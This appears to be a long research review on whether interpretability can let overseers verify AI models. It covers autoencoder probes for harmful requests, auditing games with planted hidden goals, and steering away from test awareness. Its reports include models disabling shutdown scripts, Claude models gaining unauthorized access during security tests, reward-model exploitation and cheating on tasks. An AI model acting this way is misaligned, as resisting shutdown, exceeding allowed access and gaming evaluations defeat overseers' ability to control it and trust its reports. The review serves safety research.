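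These demands had a precedent in the research program. In 2019, Olah's team was using auditing games, which were a small version of what an overseer has to do. In effect, Casper was asking the field to go back to those games.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the program was unlikely to succeed however researchers measured its success. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, the model would not have needed to be so large. A short explanation can still capture the general pattern, but it leaves out the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases.

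Proponents of this view also point to disappointing results. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that led to a classifier's decision, but they barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they changed the task's format slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance.

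The list is less damaging than it looks. Saliency maps don't reverse-engineer models, so their failure is weak evidence against a program that does. The compression argument is a good reason to doubt that a person could hold a whole model in mind, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an overseer could look up the answer to one question, which is closer to what Christiano wanted. People look up answers in databases far too large to memorize. Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on. It finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. This method still involves looking inside the model, and a single pattern for honesty can miss exceptions too.

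### What the scores measured

Sparse autoencoders are the main test of the second claim, because their developers had definite scores to improve. Researchers measured reconstruction error, which is the error in rebuilding a model's activations, and sparsity, usually the average number of features active on each word. They also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next word. Activating more features reduces the error, so researchers plotted the lowest error they reached at each level of sparsity and counted a new design as progress if it lowered the curve.

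Researchers had reason to care about this curve, since the remaining error is a sign of what a list of features leaves out. But a smaller error is not necessarily safer. If an old design misses 20% of the variation in the activations and a new one misses 15%, the new design scores better even if the missing 15% contains the one fact the overseer needed.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's team, also pointed out a weakness in the sparsity score, which depends only on the average number of features active per word. In a dictionary of 1,000 features that averages ten per word, each feature might be active on 1% of words, which is roughly what researchers hope for. Or five features might be active on every word, and the other 995 on about 0.5% each. Both dictionaries would get the same score, but features that are always active tend to be hard to interpret.

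Averaging can also make a dictionary look easier to read than it is. A dictionary could have 99,000 features that each respond to one particular pair of words, and 1,000 that represent everything else in a way nobody can follow. A researcher who samples its features at random would find 99% of them easy to explain. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each feature by how often it is active, which would reveal how much the dictionary relies on the other 1%.

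Researchers can compute all of these scores without saying what the features are for. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them.

### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported testing whether the autoencoders could help detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. They reasoned that if autoencoders were going to serve ambitious purposes later, they should already make something new possible. A request counted as harmful even if the user had talked the model into complying, so a probe had to detect what the user wanted and couldn't just predict whether the model would refuse.

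The researchers expected the autoencoder to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this.

The training set had 4,046 examples. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They made others harmless by changing the task, for instance by asking only how many words the harmful text contained. For the hardest test, they used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that hadn't appeared in training.

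They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on new ones. A probe that used the single best autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data well. With about 20 features, a probe did nearly perfectly on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

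The researchers also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, which shows the effect of reconstruction error. On familiar requests, the score fell by only 0.0018. On the new ones, with the original autoencoder, it fell by 0.048, from 0.999 to about 0.95. At those scores, the probe on the original activations would wrongly order about one pair of requests in 1,000, and the probe on the rebuilt activations about 50. The rebuilt activations had lost information about harmful intent, but the loss was hardly noticeable on familiar requests.

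The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. An early version of the probe relied heavily on a feature for question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They cleaned the data, which probably improved the ordinary probe too. But a parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws.

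That study covered 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. The researchers chose the best of five standard methods for each task, then checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices improved the results. They found no advantage with little data, unbalanced data, wrong labels or unfamiliar test examples. Autoencoder probes that combined evidence from a whole text initially beat a baseline that used only the last word on 19.6% of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% against a stronger baseline that could also use the whole text.

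Kantamneni and Engels report their most important result for the second claim in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Newer autoencoders had better reconstruction scores at the same sparsity but did not make significantly better probes, so researchers had been improving the measure without significantly improving performance on these tasks.

A reader of the DeepMind results objected that the comparison was unfair because the linear probe learned from human-labeled examples, so it was bound to find the human concept of harmful intent. An autoencoder learns without labels and might find the model's own, slightly different concept, which could be more useful for predicting what the model will do. The reader suggested testing whether the features could predict a refusal before the model had finished processing the request. Someone else argued that even a perfect autoencoder might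 do worse on the 113 tasks, because some of them may depend on very many features at once.

Both objections are reasonable, and they limit what the studies show about autoencoders. Smith and colleagues agreed that it was hard to draw a clear conclusion about why the method had failed. Even so, if an autoencoder with no reconstruction error could still fail to detect harmful intent, then lower error does not measure progress toward detecting it.

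### DeepMind's verdict on its own measures

The team responded by giving less priority to basic research on autoencoders, citing the probing results and other groups' disappointing attempts to use autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and now thought they had made significant tactical errors. They believed they would have progressed much faster if they had measured their work on practical tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. They said that zero reconstruction error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and that nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error meant.

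They also described the change of aim that critics allege. The team had always hoped its work would help make advanced AI safe, but in practice it had focused mainly on getting closer to a deep general understanding of networks.

This is strong evidence for the second claim because it comes from people who had reason to defend the earlier work. However, it covers only one team and one family of methods. Anthropic was using auditing games by early 2025, and in June 2026 its *Circuits Updates* still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Nanda and colleagues also credit sparse autoencoders with real discoveries, including internal signs of whether a model recognizes the person or thing it is asked about. The evidence supports the claim well for much of the autoencoder research of 2023 and 2024, but poorly for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

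The practical tasks did not bring back the original measure either. A probe that scores 0.999 shows that an overseer can read one known property from a model's activations, but it doesn't show what the model is aiming at.

### Where the people went

Interpretability attracted many people. Segerie reports that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, an AI safety training program, in June 2023 were about interpretability, and that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Wiblin said in his introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda thought interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, and Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had put too much into autoencoders.

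The dates don't fit the claim that people followed the new measure. Segerie's figures are from the summer of 2023, before much of the field turned to autoencoders. Newcomers were already choosing interpretability then, and Segerie's recollection suggests a simpler reason, that it let people with a background in mathematics or machine learning use what they knew. The later rush into autoencoders fits the claim better, but many of those researchers were switching from another kind of interpretability.

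Displacement also requires that these people would otherwise have worked on verification, and the figures don't show that. Some might never have entered AI safety. Outside that community, interpretability was not dominant. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from skepticism to dismissal. The third claim is right that the research program grew, but it has not been shown why it grew or what was lost as a result.

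### What defenders reply

Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI governance and alignment, objected to Segerie's whole approach. He argued that asking for the benefits in advance is the wrong way to judge new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people could hardly have imagined beforehand. Two years later, he made a similar point to DeepMind's team, using the example of asking Newton or Darwin to forecast the uses of their theories before they had developed them.

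If basic science can't wait for practical uses to show that it is working, it needs another measure of progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, proposes better measures than reconstruction error. One is to write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict the activations using only the explanations, and substitute those predictions for the real activations in the model. If the model still works well, the explanations must have captured what matters. Another is to shut off everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behavior survives. Gao reports that, by this second kind of test, researchers can now explain a simple behavior with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. A comparable circuit from 2022 involved more than 1,500 channels. The newer result comes from models trained to have simple circuits, so it may not apply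 to ordinary models.

Gao's argument is a good defense of intermediate measures, but not of the one that dominated in 2024, which was how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations. An autoencoder can do this well without anyone understanding a single feature, whereas passing Gao's first test requires correct written explanations. Gao also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests available. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns of the opposite danger, that when researchers must beat simple methods on practical tasks, the work that wins survives whether or not it produces understanding.

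Defenders can also point out that safety was a stated purpose from the beginning, since Olah ranked auditing first among the uses of interpretability in 2019. That rebuts the charge that the founders never cared about overseers, but not the second claim, which is about what researchers measured. DeepMind's team had the right purpose throughout 2024 and still spent much of the year improving a score that was a poor measure of progress toward it.

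The best reply is that the research program had no working method to displace. Christiano's designs for a well-informed overseer were incomplete, and in 2023 Segerie knew of no test of a concrete version of relaxed adversarial training. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, and that piecemeal explanations had failed to provide this understanding. If they are right, reverse-engineering was a sensible way to start working toward the transparency requirement.

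Researchers could have kept testing their work against the transparency requirement even though there was no finished solution for interpretability to push aside. If a team had scored its autoencoders with auditing games, it could have learned much sooner whether reducing reconstruction error was useful.

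## The view that partial understanding, tested on practical tasks, is enough

After its year of work on autoencoders, Google DeepMind's team concluded that both its aim and its score were wrong. In December 2025 it announced that over the previous year it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, and it urged interpretability researchers who share its goals to consider doing the same. Nanda and colleagues now judge research by whether it makes a safety problem easier to solve, and they think a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough for that.

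### Why the team gave up on the whole network

Part of the reason was that models had become more worth studying, because earlier ones rarely did the things alignment researchers worry about. By 2025 models sometimes cheated on tasks, resisted shutdown or recognized that they were being tested. Researchers had also learned to plant hidden goals in a model and study it knowing the right answer. Most existing techniques struggle with behavior such as cheating or resisting shutdown, because it involves large models that reason at length and use tools over many steps. Each word a model writes affects everything it writes next, so a circuit traced for one word covers very little of a long task.

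Older obstacles also remained. Larger autoencoders picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, so the error contained real content as well as noise. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts can take over its work, and the experiment then understates what that part was doing. Some researchers build networks that are readable from the start, but Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

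Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network has some legible structure, which explains the main features of its behavior, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes have been with the legible part, and they are willing to ignore the rest or just limit the harm it could do. They say their change of direction doesn't depend on this picture, but the picture matters a great deal to an overseer, because a rare and dangerous exception could easily be in the tail.

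Nanda, the team's leader, had already given up on the assurance that Olah hoped for. In an interview with Wiblin earlier in 2025 on the race to read AI minds, he said he saw no realistic world in which researchers understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees about it.

### From a safety goal to a proxy task

The team wants the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) to go well, but nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist yet. The team therefore starts each project with an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and turns that goal into a proxy task that can be measured on today's models. They judge a proxy by asking whether success on it would persuade them that they were closer to the North Star.

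Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang ran one such project under the team's supervision. Its North Star was to control what a model learns when the training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. In the proxy task, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data.

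Several ideas failed, including one that removed the unwanted concept from the gradients. The method that worked finds the directions in the activations that represent the concept and deletes them during training, so the model has to learn the task without using them. This doesn't require knowing how the network computes the concept. The method can also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

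Auditing games are also proxy tasks, and their ultimate aim is to find hidden goals in powerful future systems. Nanda and colleagues admire the game in which Anthropic's auditors looked for a planted goal, but note that the auditors had a dataset containing some of the documents used to plant it. Some of the winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for suspicious text. If a goal arose by accident, there might be no such documents.

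Some projects start without a task. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also supervised by the team, began by comparing a reasoning model, word by word, with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check or change its approach. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model backtracked fairly well. They guessed that training had mostly taught the reasoning model when to use skills the base model already had.

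They tested this by building a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signaled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, as expected if the guess was right. The team recommends that curiosity-driven work follow this pattern of exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then finding a test that could prove the idea wrong.

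### Trying the simplest method first

The team's investigation of shutdown resistance shows why it tries simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems on a computer and had received a message that the machine would shut down before it could finish them. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and some models did this even when the prompt explicitly asked them to allow the shutdown. One frightening explanation was that Gemini wanted to preserve itself.

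The researchers started by reading Gemini's chain of thought. Gemini appeared confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the machine shut down. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

Confusion is a good explanation of Gemini's behavior, but the experiment is weaker evidence about its goals, because a model that detected the test and aimed to look obedient would also have complied with the clearer instruction. The explanation may not extend to other models. Palisade Research, which studies risky behavior in AI systems, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

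Nanda and colleagues start with simple methods because these take less time to try, so researchers learn more per hour. Complicated methods, they argue, have more settings to adjust and more places for bugs, and companies are less likely to run them on deployed models. They no longer think that evidence from inside a model is inherently more rigorous than evidence from its behavior. They now define their field as any work that uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behavior, where they once required both. This definition includes steering a model so that it stops suspecting it is being tested, even if nobody learns why the steering works.

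### What the argument depends on

The team has two main premises: its priority is to make AGI go well, and it wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It thinks either premise alone justifies part of the approach. Researchers who only want to understand networks would still need tests that could prove them wrong, and researchers who expect AGI in 20 years would still learn faster from short-term results.

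This view also assumes that the first truly dangerous systems will resemble today's language models, which Nanda and colleagues expect if AGI comes soon. If they are wrong, success on current proxy tasks may be weak evidence about those systems, although the same would be true of most experimental safety research.

The recommendation also depends on how many people already do each kind of work. The team wants full reverse-engineering to be one approach among several, but found it hard to tell whether the field had too much of it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These rough figures suggest that reverse engineering would still have plenty of researchers if some moved to practical work.

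### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, on December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also studies how models think and how the effects of training generalize.

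Lindsey argues that safety work needs interpretability now. Developers have relied on reading what models write, but Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their newest models' written reasoning reveals less of their thinking. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors will have to read their activations.

Anthropic also has real misbehavior to explain. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The records show what Claude did, but how worrying its actions are depends partly on whether it still believed it was in a simulation. Lindsey notes that such investigations often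 depend on what a model was "thinking".

Lindsey is also concerned that alignment training often generalizes poorly, because attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team hopes interpretability will help developers predict the effects of a given kind of training. This is close to the second level of Hubinger's tech tree, where researchers can explain how training produced part of a model.

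The team still does some basic science, but no longer only on small components. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect the words a model later produces, averages these estimates over many positions in text, and uses the result to translate activations into words. In October 2026 Anthropic described a new version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The lens shows which concepts are present without tracing the circuits that produced them.

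### How the two positions compare with the original requirement

| Question | Original requirement | DeepMind's team, 2025 | Anthropic's team, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the work establish? | What a model knows, how it reasons and what it aims at | Whatever the chosen safety problem calls for | Misalignment that a model doesn't voice, and why it acted as it did |
| For whom? | An overseer deciding whether to rely on the model | Mainly safety researchers | Developers, and the public after an incident |
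| With what certainty? | Enough to justify relying on the model | Fallible evidence of several kinds | A better chance of catching and explaining problems |
| Does it survive training? | It must, if developers train on the readings | Depends on the method | Especially important, because the monitoring covers training |

Both teams have returned to Christiano's 2016 question of what a model knows or is thinking when it acts, which reconstruction error did not measure. But Christiano wanted the overseer to know everything the model knew that was relevant to its action. The teams don't promise this and instead want evidence that makes a bad decision less likely.

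DeepMind's team and Lindsey have come to differ on written reasoning. In 2025, the team saw the chain of thought as the obvious place to start, and it was enough in the Gemini shutdown case. Lindsey stresses activations because he expects written reasoning to become less informative. His view is consistent with trying simple methods first, since researchers who follow that rule move on when a simple method fails, but they may have to do so more often than the Gemini case suggests.

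Casademunt and Juang's work on training is promising because it removes a concept while the model learns, instead of rewarding the model for not triggering a detector. The model might still learn to represent the concept in directions the researchers didn't delete, and that risk depends on how completely they found the concept.

### Passing the test without understanding

Nanda and colleagues themselves raise the objection that researchers can succeed at a proxy task without getting closer to its North Star. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 lies and the model writes such a statement in its reasoning for 950 of them. The detector would score 95%, but it would catch no lies from a model that didn't write down its intention to lie.

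Their remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the real goal, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy when it fails. They add that a proxy can test understanding directly. Researchers who think they know why a model deceives should be able to predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop the deception, and they are much less likely to pass a test like that by luck.

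This reply works for failures that people anticipate, but it doesn't help much with others. A model that hides its aims is dangerous because it can fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

Lindsey is also wary of using task scores to guide research. Before the 2026 statement, he told DeepMind's team that objective tasks were useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. When his group steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting that it was being tested, several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't bring out the bad behavior that another direction exposed. A researcher who measured only whether the model mentioned tests could have stopped too soon.

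### The pragmatic interpretability trap

Another objection is that practical tests may lead researchers to abandon good tools while they are still immature. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes two ways to judge research, by what researchers learn about a model and by whether some practical measure improves. Looking inside a model takes more effort than prompting it. If both methods are judged only on the practical measure, the extra understanding doesn't count, and researchers drop any line of work that doesn't win. The essay concludes that they should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

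Suppose that prompting uncovers 80% of planted flaws and a new method of reading activations uncovers 60%. Researchers who follow the scores will drop the new method. But the main reason to want it is that it may still work if a future model learns to answer prompts evasively, and a comparison on today's models doesn't measure that advantage.

The essay's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of a sentence, and the sentence may describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain. The essay suggests that the tool fails as science and may fail at safety too. Its complaint about understanding is fair, but it is too harsh about the tool's practical value so far, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents equipped with the tool beat the alternatives at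 investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

DeepMind's team has a good answer to the unfair comparison, which is to attach conditions to a proxy task so that it resembles the future case. For instance, researchers could imitate an overseer who can't judge a superhuman model's answers by letting only a weaker model, and not themselves, read the current model's outputs. In the invented example, they could compare the two methods on a model trained to evade questions. The team also welcomes very complicated methods, including any that come from full reverse-engineering, once they have been shown to work on an important task.

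Its answer about time is less convincing. Researchers are meant to use the two-week limit to decide whether to continue, and the team accepts longer periods for work such as designing new architectures. Yet the team also reports that a group led by Christina Lu and supervised by Lindsey spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The group arrived at a practical test only after it found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. The test was whether holding that direction at a high value would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.

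Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the project might have made no progress if it had begun with proxy tasks. They think Lindsey's team can work under looser rules because it has unusually good judgment and early access to new models. That may be true, but many researchers would like to believe the same about themselves.

### Making models safer without knowing that they are safe

Richard Ngo objects to the aim of pragmatic interpretability. He distinguishes engineering, which may make models more aligned, from science, which, if it succeeds, would let people know in advance that it has succeeded. He sees ambitious interpretability as an attempt at science. He expects pragmatic interpretability to be engineering at best, and fears that it may drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies.

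Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that a good deal of such work could prevent a catastrophe. His examples included monitoring written reasoning and interpreting reasoning models. He conceded that people might not be able to know in advance that the problem was solved. Ngo accepted that engineering might reduce the risk, but he thought this would involve luck that he would rather not depend on.

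Shah may well be right about the risk, but his concession still gives up what the original proposals required. A set of partial tools could prevent many disasters and still leave an overseer unable to tell whether a particular model is trustworthy.

The researchers are open about this. Asked whether they are just giving up, Nanda and colleagues answer "Maybe?" and agree that, strictly speaking, they are giving up on complete reverse-engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) said that hoping to reverse-engineer a model to be sure it contains no deception was a narrow idea of how the field could help, and that interpretability would not solve safety by itself. People further from the research are more likely to be confused. Someone who has heard of Amodei's "MRI for AI" and then reads that interpretability researchers examined a new model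 may assume that they inspected all of it, when they may have checked only for a few known problems.

### The researchers who still want the whole network

Leo Gao defended ambitious interpretability by arguing that the field should improve its measures of understanding without giving up the aim. The best new argument on that side is that networks may be easier to read than researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* with Olah, now argues that networks mostly don't use superposition. According to a summary of his essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. About 90% seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. He also reinterprets the neurons that respond to both dogs and cars, which *Zoom In* had used to illustrate superposition.

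Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers may not need to train a huge dictionary before they can trace circuits, which would remove one of the obstacles that made DeepMind's team give up. It wouldn't by itself restore the guarantee. In a network with a million neurons, 2% is 20,000, and researchers could know each neuron's main function without knowing what the neurons do in combination.

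Other researchers are working on the misleading weights between features. These would remain even with a perfect list of features, because a network has to pass all its features through a limited number of activations. Turner and colleagues call them interference weights, and measure how much each weight in their one-layer model affects the output and whether it helps. If researchers could reliably identify the misleading weights, they might be able to delete them and read the real program in the weights that remain. This work is still far from being possible on a model the size of Claude.

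Research on individual neurons can also be tested on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for safety tasks without training any new tool. The neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A pragmatic researcher who considered only detection performance would choose the classifier.

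The neurons were more useful when the researchers didn't know what they were looking for. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Such models score worse on questions about the subject, so the training looks successful, but most of the methods tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

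## Whether looking inside a model reveals what it intends

Shone and Dunlap found signs that models trained to forget about cyberattacks had kept the knowledge. An overseer will also want to know whether such a model intends to use it. Reading a model's internals has helped with questions about intent, but the strongest evidence has usually come from changing the model or its situation and observing what it does next.

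### What finding an intention would take

Suppose a probe detects the concept of sabotage while a model works on code. The model may be planning sabotage, but it may also be checking a colleague's code for sabotage or reminding itself not to commit any. For the concept to be part of an intention, it has to guide what the model does and keep doing so when circumstances change. For example, a model that intends to sabotage a project will look for another way if someone blocks its first attempt.

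The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two things that a list of active concepts leaves out. One is how the concepts fit together. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The other is the model's attitude to the resulting statement. A model that represents a war breaking out may believe it has happened, want it to happen, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for propositional interpretability, which would recover a system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes from its internal workings.

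The ideal tool would keep a running log of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning the game, then a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win it, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also give the program's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. The program needn't have a mind for this to make sense, because Chalmers uses a loose notion of attitude on which even a thermostat represents one temperature and aims at another.

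Philosophers mostly judge what an internal state represents by what it correlates with (information) and what it leads the system to do (use). Under a common version of the use principle, a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. The CoinRun agent shows why information isn't enough. A probe might read the coin's position perfectly from the activations of an agent that ignores the coin and runs to the right. To show that the agent wants the coin, a researcher would have to change the coin's position as represented in the activations and see the agent change course.

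Researchers have come closest to meeting both standards with beliefs. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, they trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to show that its activations encoded which squares held black or white tiles. When they altered the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board, which showed that it used this information to play.

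Another experiment shows that such a belief can guide a model in some situations and not in others. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the opening "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower.

Goals are harder to detect. The Othello researchers could train their probes because they knew where every tile was. To train a probe for goals the same way, researchers would need many examples in which they already knew the model's goal. Sparse autoencoders don't need labeled examples, but they mostly find concepts. Even a feature that looks like a goal may not be one. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that was active when the model was sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery,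 let alone having flattery as a goal.

A model can also have a goal that nothing in its activations reveals. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep, and Chalmers suggests that a network holds inactive attitudes of this kind in its weights. A log of active attitudes would therefore omit a hostile goal that stays inactive until someone factors RSA-2048.

One objection to the whole project is that there may be no single correct log. According to interpretivism, having a belief or desire is just behaving in a way that an interpreter can best explain by attributing it. But many combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behavior. The robot on the three-by-three grid may go to corner A because it wants to reach A, or only to protect its goal of reaching B. If both interpretations fit equally well, a log that lists one of them reflects the interpreter's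 choice, not a fact about the robot. Chalmers accepts that theories based on use often leave cases undecided.

The objection is weak against this example because the two interpretations predict different behavior from the robot once training ends. Examining the robot's internals could also distinguish between them sooner. If two interpretations predict the same action in every situation, an overseer has little reason to care which is right.

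The objection is much stronger against a model that doesn't follow any one goal for long. If a model pursues different goals depending on how a request is worded, even a perfect tool couldn't reveal its intention, because it would have none stable enough to reveal. Whether language models have settled dispositions to act is still an open question.

### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

Researchers can plant a goal in a model and then test whether other people can find it. Olah's team played a simple version of this auditing game in 2019 with an altered image classifier. Winning that game meant finding a mechanism rather than an intention, because an image classifier only labels pictures and has no plans.

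In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have something closer to an intention. They wanted it to seek high scores from reward models, which are the models that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it exploited the others too, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

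This is the best evidence that the researchers had planted a goal and not just a set of habits. A model that had only picked up a habit of adding chocolate to recipes would have no reason to exploit a different error it had only read about, but a model that wants high scores from reward models would. The researchers established this consistency across situations by observing the model's behavior, and they knew what to test because they had designed the goal.

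Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. Three could study its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies.

| | With the training data | Without the training data |
|---|---|---|
| With the weights | Three teams, all successful | No team |
| Without the weights | No team | One team, unsuccessful |

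The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the model's goal, and searches of the training data. The result shows that an outsider who can only talk to a model may miss a goal that better-equipped investigators find. It doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the unsuccessful team had neither the weights nor the training data.

We would learn more from testing the two missing conditions, in which a team has only the training data or only the weights. A team with only the training data might well have won, because some of the winning solutions closely resembled a text search. A team with only the weights would have been closer to the position of an overseer whose model had acquired a goal by accident.

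Nanda and colleagues still count extracting a hidden goal among the things sparse autoencoders have proved useful for. They think these tools are good at finding the unexpected, but that researchers who know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it. An auditor searching for a hidden goal doesn't know what to look for. Suppose a feature for errors in reward models is active while a model writes a soup recipe. The auditor can then test whether the model will put chocolate in the soup, though the active feature alone doesn't establish what the model wants.

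The planted goal was probably easier to recognize than an accidental one would be. The model had learned it from English documents, so its internal concepts probably matched ideas the auditors already had.

### A model that recognized its tests

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Nobody had planted this suspicion in the model, and it complicated the testing. Anthropic described the problem in the model's system card, the safety report it published with the model.

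A score of zero doesn't show that a model never misbehaves, even if the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of getting through 100 independent scenarios without a lapse. The score is even harder to interpret if the model does suspect a test.

Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to remove the suspicion by looking for directions in the model's activations that might represent it, then steering the model away from each one as it worked through the scenarios. Some directions were simply the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and those for "The following is a real scenario".

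| Condition | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without steering | 0% |
| With most steering settings | 0 to 5% |
| With the worst settings | Up to 8 to 9% |
| The previous model | About 11% |

The model mentioned tests less often under steering. As a control, the researchers steered it along random directions, which did not reduce these mentions or bring out misaligned actions. It is therefore unlikely that just any disturbance of the activations would have had the same effect.

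But the control doesn't rule out side effects of the directions that worked. A direction that separates fictional from real scenarios might also represent something else, such as how cautious the model is. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such experiments, because a researcher has to verify that the change in behavior comes from the loss of suspicion. Where a direction stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't otherwise change its behavior, either the model still suspected a test without saying so, or something besides suspicion had also made it behave well.

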